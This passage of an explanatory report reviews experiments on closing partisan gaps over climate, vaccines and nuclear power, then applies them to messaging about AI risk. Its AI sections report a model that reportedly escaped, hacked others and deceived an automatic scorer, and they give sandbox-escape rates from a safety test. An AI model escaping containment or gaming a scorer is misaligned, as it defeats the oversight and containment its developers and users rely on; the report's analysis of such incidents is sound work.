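A change of government would offer a fairer test. If elite cues explain the gap, it should shrink or reverse again under a Democratic president who embraced AI companies while Republican leaders attacked them. If liberals remained much more worried under that president, the case that values explain the gap would be much stronger. Researchers could also run an experiment without waiting for an election, by giving Americans the same report of AI misbehavior and randomly varying which party's leaders call for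 action. Measuring concern before and after would also show how much of the effect comes from the report itself.

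## What narrowed the gap on climate, vaccines and nuclear power?

For about twenty years, researchers have tested ways of talking about climate change, vaccines and nuclear power to people who disagree about them. They have mostly measured whether a message changes the average person's view, rather than whether it brings two groups closer together.

Suppose two groups are the same size. A message that raises concern by 6 points in the more concerned group and 2 in the other raises the average by 4 points but widens the gap by 4. A message that raises concern by 1 point in the more concerned group and 5 in the other raises the average by only 3 points but narrows the gap by 4. To narrow the gap while raising concern overall, a message has to move the less concerned group more. Coppock found that persuasion usually produces parallel updating, in which both groups shift by about the same amount,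 so the gap stays about the same.

Researchers need a large study to detect a difference in how a message affects two groups. If the groups are equal in size, the estimate of that difference is twice as uncertain as the estimate of the message's average effect, so detecting a difference as large as the average effect takes about four times as many participants. A study that reports no difference between Democrats and Republicans may have been too small to find one.

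Unequal exposure, which can widen a gap, can also narrow one if mostly unconcerned people receive the message.

### Who makes the argument

People judge an argument partly by who seems to be making it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) tested this with 1,538 American adults in *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn’t, and Why?* All of them read that public health experts disagreed about vaccinating every girl against HPV. Then 254 gave their opinions immediately, while 252 first read one paragraph for vaccination and one against.

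The other 1,032 read the same two paragraphs next to photographs of two invented professors and lists of their books. The researchers created four professors in all and paired them with the arguments at random. All four were white men, so that race and sex would not affect the results. One had supposedly written *The War on American Manhood*, and another *Three Social Evils: Sexism, Racism, and Homophobia*. In earlier trials, people had reliably guessed each man's values from his picture and books.

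The table gives estimates for a typical person with each worldview. The scale runs from 1 to 4, and a higher number means the person sees more risk in the vaccine relative to its benefits.

| What people read | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 2.38 | 2.22 | 0.16 |
| Arguments with no author | 3.09 | 2.52 | 0.57 |
| Each side's advocate argues as expected | 3.27 | 2.44 | 0.83 |
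| Each side's advocate argues against expectation | 2.93 | 2.77 | 0.16 |
| Reader is equally close to both advocates | 3.10 | 2.60 | 0.50 |

The gap between hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians was widest when a man like the hierarchical individualists opposed the vaccine and a man like the egalitarian communitarians supported it. The gap almost closed when the two men swapped sides.

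Swapping the advocates only brought the gap back to where it was among people who had read nothing (top row of the table), which makes one of the field's most striking results less impressive. Both groups also rated the vaccine 0.55 points riskier than those people did. This comparison is loose because the researchers ran the advocate test in August 2007, four months after the rest. The advocate figures also come from a statistical model and are not averages for people who saw those exact pairings. The swap had an estimated benefit of 0.67 points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 1.1.

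Kahan and his coauthors advised against arranging unexpected endorsements, because people who suspect manipulation will trust the message less. In 2007 Rick Perry, the conservative governor of Texas, ordered HPV vaccination for schoolgirls, which seemed like an endorsement that might reassure other conservatives. Then news emerged that Merck, which made the vaccine, had contributed to his campaign, and the legislature overturned the order.

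The researchers preferred a debate in which people with varied values actually appear on both sides. Their closest test of this is in the bottom row of the table. The gap there was 0.50, well below 0.83 but about the same as with anonymous arguments, so varied speakers seem to prevent extra division without removing much of the division that the arguments themselves cause.

Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, tested an unexpected messenger outside the laboratory. They made a 27-second advertisement from Fox News interviews in which Donald Trump spoke in favor of COVID-19 vaccination, and spent $100,000 showing it on YouTube in October 2021. According to Stanford News (2022), about 6 million people saw the ad, and the researchers compared the 1,083 counties assigned to receive it with 1,085 similar ones.

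The researchers estimated that the ad produced 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 across the 1,014 counties in their final analysis. Each extra vaccination cost less than a dollar. But if the ad had done nothing, chance would still have produced an increase this large about one time in ten, so most researchers would not treat the result as established. The estimate also implies one extra vaccination for every 58 viewers, which would be a surprisingly large effect for a 27-second ad.

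The team left out counties where at least half of people were already vaccinated, according to WashU's *Study*, so if the ad worked, it narrowed the difference between places with low and high vaccination rates. County totals don't show whether the extra people vaccinated were Trump's supporters, so the trial doesn't show whether the gap between parties narrowed. Larsen's team later approached social media and pharmaceutical companies about a larger campaign and found them very hesitant to use Trump as the messenger.

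### Remedies that people like

Kahan's theory implies that people resist evidence of a danger partly because they dislike the usual remedy. If so, mentioning a different remedy should make the same evidence easier to accept. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues tested this on 1,500 Americans and 1,500 English people in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (2015). Geoengineering means deliberately altering the environment on a huge scale to offset warming, for example by spraying clouds so they reflect more sunlight. Kahan expected it to appeal to hierarchical individualists because it treats technology as the solution to warming rather than the cause.

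Participants first read one of three news stories. In the first, scientists called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In the second, scientists called for investment in geoengineering. The third was about paying for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, assembled from real research papers, which warned that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought. They rated how sound and convincing the research was.

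*Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, an earlier draft by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, reports that the two worldview groups disagreed less about the research after reading about geoengineering than after reading about carbon limits. Hierarchical individualists rated the research 0.17 points higher on a standardized scale, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 points lower. More than half of the narrowing therefore came from egalitarian communitarians, the more concerned group, becoming less convinced.

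The gap was also about the same size after the geoengineering story as after the one about traffic lights. And the stories made no significant difference to the gap in how dangerous people thought climate change was. Kahan and his coauthors reply that nobody in real life reads climate science after a story about traffic lights, and that news about the problem comes with proposals for solving it, so the fair comparison is between one proposal and another. That defense is reasonable, but it makes the finding mainly a warning against presenting a danger as an argument for a single policy that half the audience dislikes.

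In the experiment, people who read about geoengineering were slightly more concerned about climate change than those who read about traffic lights. This is evidence against the common worry that hearing about a technical fix makes people complacent.

### Telling people what experts think

Most people underestimate how much scientists agree about climate change. In 2015, Sander van der Linden and colleagues proposed the gateway belief model, in which people who learn that nearly all climate scientists agree become more convinced that the climate is changing, that humans are the cause and that it is worrying. In the model, these beliefs then increase their support for public action.

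Kahan (2017), in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, reanalyzed the 2015 data and objected that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from a comparison group in their beliefs about climate change or support for action. Van der Linden and his coauthors replied in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* that the message had directly changed key beliefs and indirectly raised support for action.

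The disagreement is about whether an indirect effect can prove that a message increased support. Suppose a message raises people's estimates of scientific agreement by 10 points, and people whose estimates are 10 points higher are usually 1 point more supportive of climate policy. Combining these gives an indirect effect of 1 point. But the researchers randomized only who saw the message, not people's estimates. People who think scientists agree may support climate policy for some other reason, such as the newspaper they read, in which case raising their estimates wouldn't increase their support. *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, again found the chain of relationships. A safer test of whether a message increases support is to compare everyone who saw it with everyone who didn't.

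*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov et al., 2024) made that comparison with 10,527 people. Before seeing any message, participants guessed on average that 85 percent of climate scientists agreed that human-caused climate change is happening. The message gave the figure as 97 percent. The last column of the table shows what percentage of those who saw the message ended up above the average person who didn't. If the message had no effect, this would be 50 percent.

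| Outcome | Effect in standard deviations | Share above the average for people who didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54% |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51% |

The message corrected people's idea of what scientists think but had very little other effect. The data slightly favored no effect on support for public action.

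Right-leaning people corrected their estimates a little more than left-leaning people did. The evidence for this difference was weak with the standard message but very strong with a longer version, which added that 88 percent of experts consider climate change a crisis. Right-leaning people moved more as a group mostly because more of them started with low estimates and so had further to move. Among people who started from the same estimate, such as 75 percent, left-leaning people moved further.

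The message narrowed the gap in what people think scientists believe, but probably not the gap in worry. Belief that the climate is changing rose more among people who had started with low estimates of scientific agreement, but Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence against a similar extra effect on their worry or support for action. The participants were mostly urban and university-educated, and had come to the survey through social media, so the unconcerned people among them may not have been typical.

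The results for vaccines are more encouraging, at least in the Czech Republic. For *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (2022), Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues surveyed 9,650 doctors and found that 89 percent trusted the approved vaccines. When the public guessed that figure, the average answer was 61 percent and the most common was 50. In March 2021, before most adults could get a vaccine, the researchers showed the doctors' real answers to half of a nationally representative sample of 2,101 people and nothing to the other half. They then asked everyone about their vaccinations in eleven more surveys through November.

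Between July and November, people who had seen the doctors' answers were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose than those who had not. Since 70 to 75 percent of the people who had not seen the answers were vaccinated, this cut the number of unvaccinated people by roughly a seventh. The difference did not fade, and people who had seen the answers were also about 4 points more likely to want a booster. To check that participants weren't saying what the researchers wanted to hear, the team had a different survey company ask the same people about their vaccinations and also requested details from official certificates. Neither check suggested that false reports explained the result.

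The information's effect on vaccination came from people who had not intended to get vaccinated. People who already planned to get vaccinated mostly did so, which left little room for the information to affect them. This pattern is consistent with a narrowing gap, but Bartoš and colleagues call the finding tentative because it came from exploratory subgroup comparisons.

Other experiments on medical consensus had conflicting results. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reported that telling Americans about the consensus made their attitudes to childhood vaccines more favorable and reduced belief in the discredited link with autism, but the sample was small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found that people who perceived more agreement among experts were more supportive of vaccination, but that raising their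 estimates of agreement did not increase their support.

Timing may explain part of the conflict. The studies with the negative result took place in December 2021, when vaccines had been freely available for months and many people who still refused them had presumably made up their minds. Most of the Czech participants saw the doctors' answers before they had to decide whether to get vaccinated.

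The Czech information might also work better than a statement about climate scientists for three reasons. The public was wrong about doctors by 28 points and about climate scientists by 12. The doctors were reporting what they would do themselves. And a mistake about a vaccine, unlike one about the climate, has consequences for the person who makes it.

### Comparing many messages

An experiment that tests only one message can make that message seem unusually effective. Some researchers have therefore tested many messages at once, on similar people and with the same questions.

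The largest comparison of climate messages so far involved nearly 250 researchers and more than 59,000 people in 63 countries, according to Anthropocene's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Madalina Vlasceanu and her colleagues tested eleven approaches. Making climate change feel closer to home strengthened belief in it most, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support most, by nearly 3 points. None of the approaches made people work harder on a tedious task that would get real trees planted, and several made them do less.

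These effects were largely limited to people who weren't already skeptical, so the messages raised average belief but probably widened the gap slightly. A campaign that chose its message from the overall averages could widen the gap without noticing.

A more recent American study tested the ten climate messages that other researchers had cited most. *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides* (Reinhart and Pobis, 2026) reports that several of them shifted attitudes among both Democrats and Republicans. Telling people about the scientific consensus did the most to strengthen the belief that the world has warmed, but only by a few percentage points. No message made people more likely to say they would donate to environmental groups. The study's lead author, Jan Voelkel, compared such messages to a session of physical therapy, because a single one does not fix the problem permanently.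 The movement in both parties should ease fears of a backlash, but it doesn't mean the parties ended up closer together.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to get people to advocate for climate action publicly, politically and financially. Goldwert told The Stanford Daily (*Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds*, 2026) that what works depends on the outcome and the audience. The 63-country results support her. The bleakest message, full of frightening consequences, made people about 12 points more likely to share information about climate change, but it also reduced the effort they put into getting trees planted.

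### Corrections, fear and more facts

In the best-known study of how vaccine messages fail, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents to see one of four messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, or something unrelated. One message explained that there is no evidence the vaccine causes autism, another described the diseases it prevents, a third showed pictures of sick children, and the fourth told the story of a baby who nearly died of measles.

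None of the four messages made parents more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The correction about autism reduced belief that vaccines cause it, but among the parents with the least favorable views of vaccines, it also lowered the share who said they would probably vaccinate from about 70 to 45 percent. Parents who saw the frightening pictures were more likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, and those who read the frightening story about the baby were more likely to expect serious side effects.

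Because reluctant parents became less willing to vaccinate, the gap in intentions widened even though the gap in factual belief may have narrowed. However, that result comes from a small part of the sample and measures only what parents said they would do, and other experiments have seldom found this kind of backfire. The more dependable finding is that a person can accept a correction and still not want the vaccine. Autism may have been only one of a reluctant parent's objections, or a reason the parent found after deciding.

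Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined results from over a hundred papers in 2015 and found that frightening messages usually change attitudes and behavior somewhat, and more so when they also tell people what they can do about the danger. A parent who sees a picture of a child with measles can respond by vaccinating, but if she already fears the vaccine, the picture may only make her more anxious about her child's health in general.

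People who advise communicators often say that facts don't change minds. They usually cite Kahan's survey on scientific literacy, in which no one was given new facts. In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, Tohidi, Balietti and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 American climate skeptics an article to read. A third of them got one on an unrelated subject, and the rest got one of 60 real news articles about climate change.

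The articles raised skeptics' concern by more than 0.2 standard deviations, about four times the effect on worry in the 27-country test. Climate advocates had predicted no effect on skeptics, and other skeptics had predicted that the articles would backfire. The researchers had picked the 60 articles that people expected to be the most persuasive from a much larger collection, so ordinary news might have less effect. Neither donations nor average support for climate policy changed, though policy support rose among the milder skeptics.

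Everyone in this experiment was a skeptic, so it can't show whether the same articles would have affected concerned readers just as much. It does suggest that a news organization with a skeptical audience could narrow the gap by running such articles, if the audience read them.

A popular alternative to presenting more facts is to frame the issue in terms of the audience's moral values. Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) describe how some researchers have increased support for environmental action by appealing to values they presume conservatives hold, such as purity. But results are mixed, and *Preregistration*, a plan for testing 20 ways of raising trust in climate scientists, cites a 2025 experiment in which messages tailored to American conservatives did not change their trust in scientists.

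### Curiosity and deliberation

Kahan, Asheley Landrum and colleagues (2017) looked for people whose interest in science does not make them more partisan. They measured science curiosity, the inclination to seek out scientific information for pleasure, partly by letting people choose what to read. Liberals and conservatives who knew more science were again further apart on climate change. More curious Americans, both liberal and conservative, were more concerned about it, and were no further apart than less curious ones.

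The researchers also let people choose between climate stories with different headlines. Less curious people tended to choose a story that suited their politics. The most curious often chose a story that promised a surprise, even when it went against their side. This fits the idea that curious people see more unwelcome evidence and let it affect them.

Concern rose with curiosity by roughly similar amounts on both sides, so the gap remained among the most curious. People often describe curiosity as a cure for polarization, but that overstates the result. The study also compared people who already differed in curiosity. Making someone more curious might not have the same effect, and nobody has shown that a public campaign can make people more curious.

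Governments have tried a slower method for nuclear power, giving a group of citizens time to study the question together. In 2017, South Korea's government stopped work on two half-built reactors and asked 471 citizens to decide whether to finish them. They spent about a month reading, questioning experts and talking to one another. At the start, 37 percent wanted to finish the reactors, 28 percent to cancel them, and the rest were undecided. When they had to choose at the end, 59.5 percent voted to finish and 40.5 percent to cancel.

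Both camps grew, because undecided people made up their minds. Support for finishing the reactors rose most among people in their twenties and thirties, who had been among the least supportive, so the difference between age groups narrowed. There was no comparison group that skipped the discussions, and some people might have changed their views that month anyway.

The government accepted the verdict even though the president had campaigned against nuclear power. That acceptance may be deliberation's most useful result, since a large minority still disagreed. Deliberation did not settle the wider question of nuclear policy. The same citizens favored reducing nuclear power in the long run, and the next president reversed that policy.

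South Australia got the opposite answer in 2016, when it asked a jury of about 350 citizens whether the state should store other countries' spent nuclear fuel for profit. Two thirds said it should not pursue the idea under any circumstances, and many of them distrusted the government's ability to manage it. Learning more about a nuclear project evidently doesn't make people favor it if they doubt the organization in charge.

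Kahan and his coauthors suggested in the HPV study that deliberation may work better when participants hear people with varied values on each side. That would be worth testing directly, because organizers can control who speaks at a citizens' meeting far more easily than who speaks on television.

### Ranking the methods

This ranking is based on how strong the evidence is for each method's effect on the gap and how long that effect lasted. It gives more weight to changes in what people do than to changes in their opinions, because an experiment can easily produce a small change on a survey scale that has no consequences.

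| Method | Effect on the gap | How long it lasted | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting doctors' trust in a vaccine | Probably narrowed it, by persuading reluctant people | At least eight months | One country, exploratory result for subgroups |
| Reporting climate scientists' agreement | Narrowed it for beliefs about scientists, with little sign of this for worry | Days to weeks | Effects on personal views are very small |
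| News articles aimed at skeptics | Would narrow it if mainly skeptics read them | Measured at once | No concerned readers for comparison |
| Advocates with unexpected or varied values | Narrowed it compared with a conventional debate | Measured at once | One experiment, estimates from a model |
| A more congenial remedy | Narrowed it only compared with an unwelcome remedy | Measured at once | No narrowing in perceived danger |
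| Citizens' deliberation on nuclear power | Narrowed differences between age groups in South Korea | Until the vote | No comparison group |
| An ad with an unexpected politician | Unknown between parties | Weeks | Result could easily be chance |
| Science curiosity | No wider among curious people | Not applicable | Nobody changed people's curiosity |
| Correcting the autism myth | Widened it for intentions to vaccinate | Measured at once | Depends on a small subgroup |

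The Czech trial ranks first because it changed what people did and tracked them for months. Not every announcement of expert agreement should be expected to produce a 4-point change, since the doctors were unusually united and the public was unusually wrong about what they thought. The 27-country study is larger and is a better guide to politically contested subjects where the person being persuaded has little to gain.

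### Agreeing on something false

Narrowing the gap is a poor goal if people end up agreeing on a mistake. In the HPV experiment, the groups' views were closest after they read arguments from unexpected advocates, but both groups then saw the vaccine as riskier than people who had read nothing did. Since the vaccine is safe and prevents cancer, most doctors would prefer the small disagreement among those who had read nothing.

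The geoengineering experiment raises the same problem. The gap narrowed partly because egalitarian communitarians thought less of research based on real climate science. Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, also complained that the geoengineering story participants read misrepresented the science. If he is right, participants became more open-minded about one scientific claim because the story misled them about another.

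Kahan and his coauthors say they wanted people with different values to consider evidence without feeling that it threatened their way of life, and that they never aimed to get people to accept a particular conclusion. They expected people who considered evidence this way to converge on the truth over time, but a single experiment can't test that.

A better measure would include how far each group is from the best available estimate. Suppose the right answer is 80, and two groups answer 40 and 70. If both move to 55, the gap disappears, but they are still wrong by 25 on average, as before. If they move to 46 and 78, the gap grows from 30 to 32, but the average error falls to 18. The second result is better for making sound decisions. Researchers can calculate this error for estimates of the share of doctors who trust a vaccine, because they can survey the doctors, but not for estimates of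 the chance that AI agents will escape human control, because nobody knows the right answer.

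## What works when the message is about AI risk?

Researchers have run far fewer experiments on messages about AI risk than on messages about climate change or vaccines, and most of the AI messages they tested were predictions or arguments. Engagious, a firm that tests messages on focus groups, has come closest to testing a report of AI misbehavior.

### Executives' warnings and a real break-in

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants listened to a script that argued for regulating AI and turned a dial to show how they felt about each part. The script began with familiar problems, such as lost jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moved on to future catastrophes, including AI threatening humans without anyone directing it.

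In the first round, on July 28 and 29, the script said people should take the catastrophes seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on August 13 and 20, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm concluded that the new script worked with liberal and conservative men and women.

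This suggests that people discount a general warning from someone selling a product more than they discount an actual event with a victim. It is also slight evidence against the theory that conservatives reject the danger because accepting it would invite regulation. Both scripts argued for regulation, so that motive should have made conservatives resist the second as much as the first.

But Engagious changed other things between the rounds. In the second script, it acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have preempted that objection. It also replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants hadn't believed about themselves, with a claim that AI is dehumanizing, which scored better. Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and more news about the attack came out between the rounds.

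Engagious does not state how many people took part or who paid for the work. A focus group usually has around ten members, so the results may come from only a few dozen people. A client who wanted AI regulation would have welcomed the finding that the pro-regulation script worked and the opposing script about AI's benefits was weak.

The account of the attack may have given participants a partly wrong impression. In Engagious's outline, the model escaped, hacked others and engaged in "deception," which people will probably take to mean that it lied to humans. Six days after the last session, the outside investigators reported that the deception was aimed mostly at an automatic scorer.

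National polls are also a reason for caution. If the story of the attack persuades conservatives, their concern should have risen over the summer, but in YouGov's September poll it was about the same as in 2023. Perhaps most conservatives still hadn't heard the story, as in the focus groups. Those who had may also have heard that President Trump opposed slowing AI down, which was not in Engagious's script.

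### The speaker and the statement

The conservatives in the first round may have distrusted the executives, or they may have found predictions of catastrophe far-fetched no matter who made them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to attribute the same words to different speakers, as Kahan's group did with arguments about the HPV vaccine.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* compares well-known speakers, but it can't separate the effect of the speaker from that of the statement because each speaker's statement was different. In a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, voters agreed more strongly with Pope Leo XIV and Republican senator Josh Hawley than with AI investor Marc Andreessen. The Pope's statement was that AI must be designed for the human good, Hawley's was that AI is a threat, and Andreessen's was that AI may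 be one of the best things people have ever produced. Hardly anyone disagrees with the Pope's statement, whoever says it. The comparison shows which opinions are popular, and the institute has an interest in showing that caution is popular because it wants tighter rules on AI companies.

Zhang (2026) used a much better design in an April experiment with 635 Chinese adults. Each participant spent 40 seconds looking at an invented social media post about a risk from AI. Zhang randomly attributed it to scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. Participants rated their trust in AI before and after seeing the post, and also how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. The public release contains the raw answers but no analysis.

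That experiment had about 106 people per source, so it could reliably detect only large differences between any two sources, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more. By comparison, telling people that climate scientists agree raised their worry by 0.05. Even a clear result might not apply to the United States, where trust in the government depends partly on which party runs it. Field's experiment with AI experts was also small, with only about 22 readers for each warning.

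### Do stories about extinction distract people?

Many critics of extinction warnings say that these warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw five about present harms, such as biased decisions, or about AI's benefits, and a comparison group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

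The catastrophe headlines made people more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These are the changes in people's views of present harms after reading the same headlines:

| Experiment | What people rated about present harms | Scale | Change | Clear after correcting for many tests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
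| February 2024 (3,000 people) | Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| May 2024 (3,000 people) | How likely they are | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| May 2024 | How big their impact would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just missed |
| June 2024 (4,800 people) | Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| June 2024 | Whether AI can cause them | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| June 2024 | How likely they are | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
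| June 2024 | How big their impact would be | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The correction in the last column matters because the researchers registered 69 predictions in advance, and with that many, some will look right by luck. Only the −0.42 result suggests distraction, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. People also still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe after reading about catastrophe. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

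This is the strongest experiment on AI risk messages, but it answers only part of the critics' objection. A person can worry about extinction and discrimination at the same time, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human-like, accepts that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but says that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention are open questions.

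The experiment also added headlines about catastrophe to what people would otherwise have read, whereas an editor may run an extinction story in place of one about biased hiring software. A closer test of distraction would compare people who read about catastrophe with people who read about present harms.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, go further than the critics and argue that talking about extinction fails even as a way of reducing the risk of extinction. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press governments for AI safety rules. They note that years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement, and they give three psychological reasons:

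- People avoid thinking about death, so they dismiss a message that everyone may die.
- People underestimate how fast things grow when each increase builds on the last one, so they find rapid progress in AI hard to believe.
- People engage with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

They therefore recommend starting with what AI may do to people's jobs and children. They expect public anger about these harms to produce rules, such as safety testing before release and outside audits, that would also protect against catastrophe. They admit that the anger might not produce such rules, because a government could satisfy parents with an age limit on chatbots and go no further.

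An October 2025 study tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. On average, messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, and messages about extinction came last. Extinction ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

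This method forces people to choose, so it can't show whether a message has any effect. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 still has to pick a least compelling one each time. People are also poor judges of what persuades. In the study of climate skeptics by Tohidi and colleagues, other skeptics predicted that the news articles would backfire, but the articles raised concern. Even the winning theme may not mobilize people. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw losing one as political, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

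The other studies support some of this argument. Hoes and Gilardi also found that people think present harms are likelier than catastrophe. But people who read about catastrophe in their experiment became more convinced that AI could cause one, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people shut such messages out. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

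The Engagious sessions suggest that a campaign for safety rules doesn't have to convince people that AI could cause extinction. In the first round, participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the final script included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for turning off AI in a crisis. Conservatives were more receptive to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general, which fits the research on remedies for climate change.

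But worrying about present harms did not by itself make people worry about catastrophic risks. The first script also began with jobs and children, but conservatives still found the catastrophes implausible. Engagious had expected this opening to make the script credible enough to introduce the larger dangers. It said it had not foreseen that people would need a real example of harm.

An example of that kind fits the theory in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* better than it fits the advice to avoid the subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argues that people can't engage with distant catastrophes, but that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because nuclear war wasn't distant. Everyone, it says, had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered bombed cities. The paper came out eight months before the public learned of the Hugging Face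 attack, which was far smaller than Hiroshima but gave people an actual case to picture.

### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard talk

Trippenbach and colleagues use "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" as an example of a message most people will dismiss. The phrase is the title of a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that AI much more capable than humans would kill everyone. In March 2026, Soares presented the argument at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, spent another 35 answering objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions from the audience.

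Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report what attendees thought before and after. The main question asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, but the change depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

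| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk, so a lower starting point does not explain why the newcomers moved more. A plausible explanation is that people who already knew the arguments had taken them into account. The table is weak evidence that experts become less worried, because the whole −4 comes from two people who each moved down by about 20 points.

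Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values. Alternatively, the talk may have affected people's memory of what they knew before it. Survey respondents reported their earlier familiarity only at the end, and someone who had just heard several surprising arguments might decide they had known little beforehand.

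The main weakness is that people chose to attend a talk with that title, so few of them were inclined to dismiss the subject. The audience's estimates started at around 50 percent, while AI researchers who were asked a similar question in a 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5 percent. Ninety-three percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

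The study also had no comparison group, and half the audience did not answer both surveys. Some may have raised their estimates because they thought the organizers wanted them to, though the answers were anonymous. One of the two authors was the speaker. The surveys show that some people will listen to a blunt argument about extinction for an hour and become more worried, but they provide no evidence about people who would never attend.

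### Grading the evidence

The grades below separate evidence that a message raises concern from evidence that it narrows the gap between groups.

| Study | People | Random assignment to messages | Evidence on concern | Evidence on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Yes | Strong, for an immediate change | None, because the main results are averages for everyone |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Everyone compared several messages | Weak, because it measures preferences | Weak |
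| Engagious | Not stated | No | Weak | Weak, but the only study to retell a real incident |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | No | Weak | None |
| Institute for Family Studies | Almost 6,200 | No | None | None |

In an experiment by Jungherr and colleagues, reading about deceptive uses of AI in political campaigns made people more supportive of banning powerful AI. That would also count as strong evidence that a message can raise concern, but the message was about people misusing AI rather than AI misbehaving. None of these studies randomly assigned liberals and conservatives to read different accounts of the same AI misbehavior, so anyone writing such an account has to infer what works mostly from research on other risks.

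### One test result written three ways

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, along with the results of its safety tests. In one test, the company put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an AI away from everything else. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) compares this with 39 percent for an earlier model, Mythos 5, and 3.3 percent for another recent model, Opus 5.5.

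An alarming headline might be:

> Anthropic's Newest AI Still Reaches Outside Its Sandbox

A reassuring one might be:

> New Claude Model Breaks Sandbox Limits 92 Percent Less Often

Both are accurate, but the first leaves out how rarely it happened, and the second leaves out that it happened at all in a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The improvement is 92 percent compared with Mythos 5, but only 6 percent compared with Opus 5.5. If Anthropic had run 1,000 scenarios with each model, that 6 percent would be a difference of two scenarios, which could easily be chance.

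The headlines in the security press were closer to the reassuring version. Pogorelec led with stronger bug hunting and "less sandbox-breaking behavior." Kovacs (2026) used a similar headline, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, though the summary under it mentioned that the testing was controlled.

A fuller version could read:

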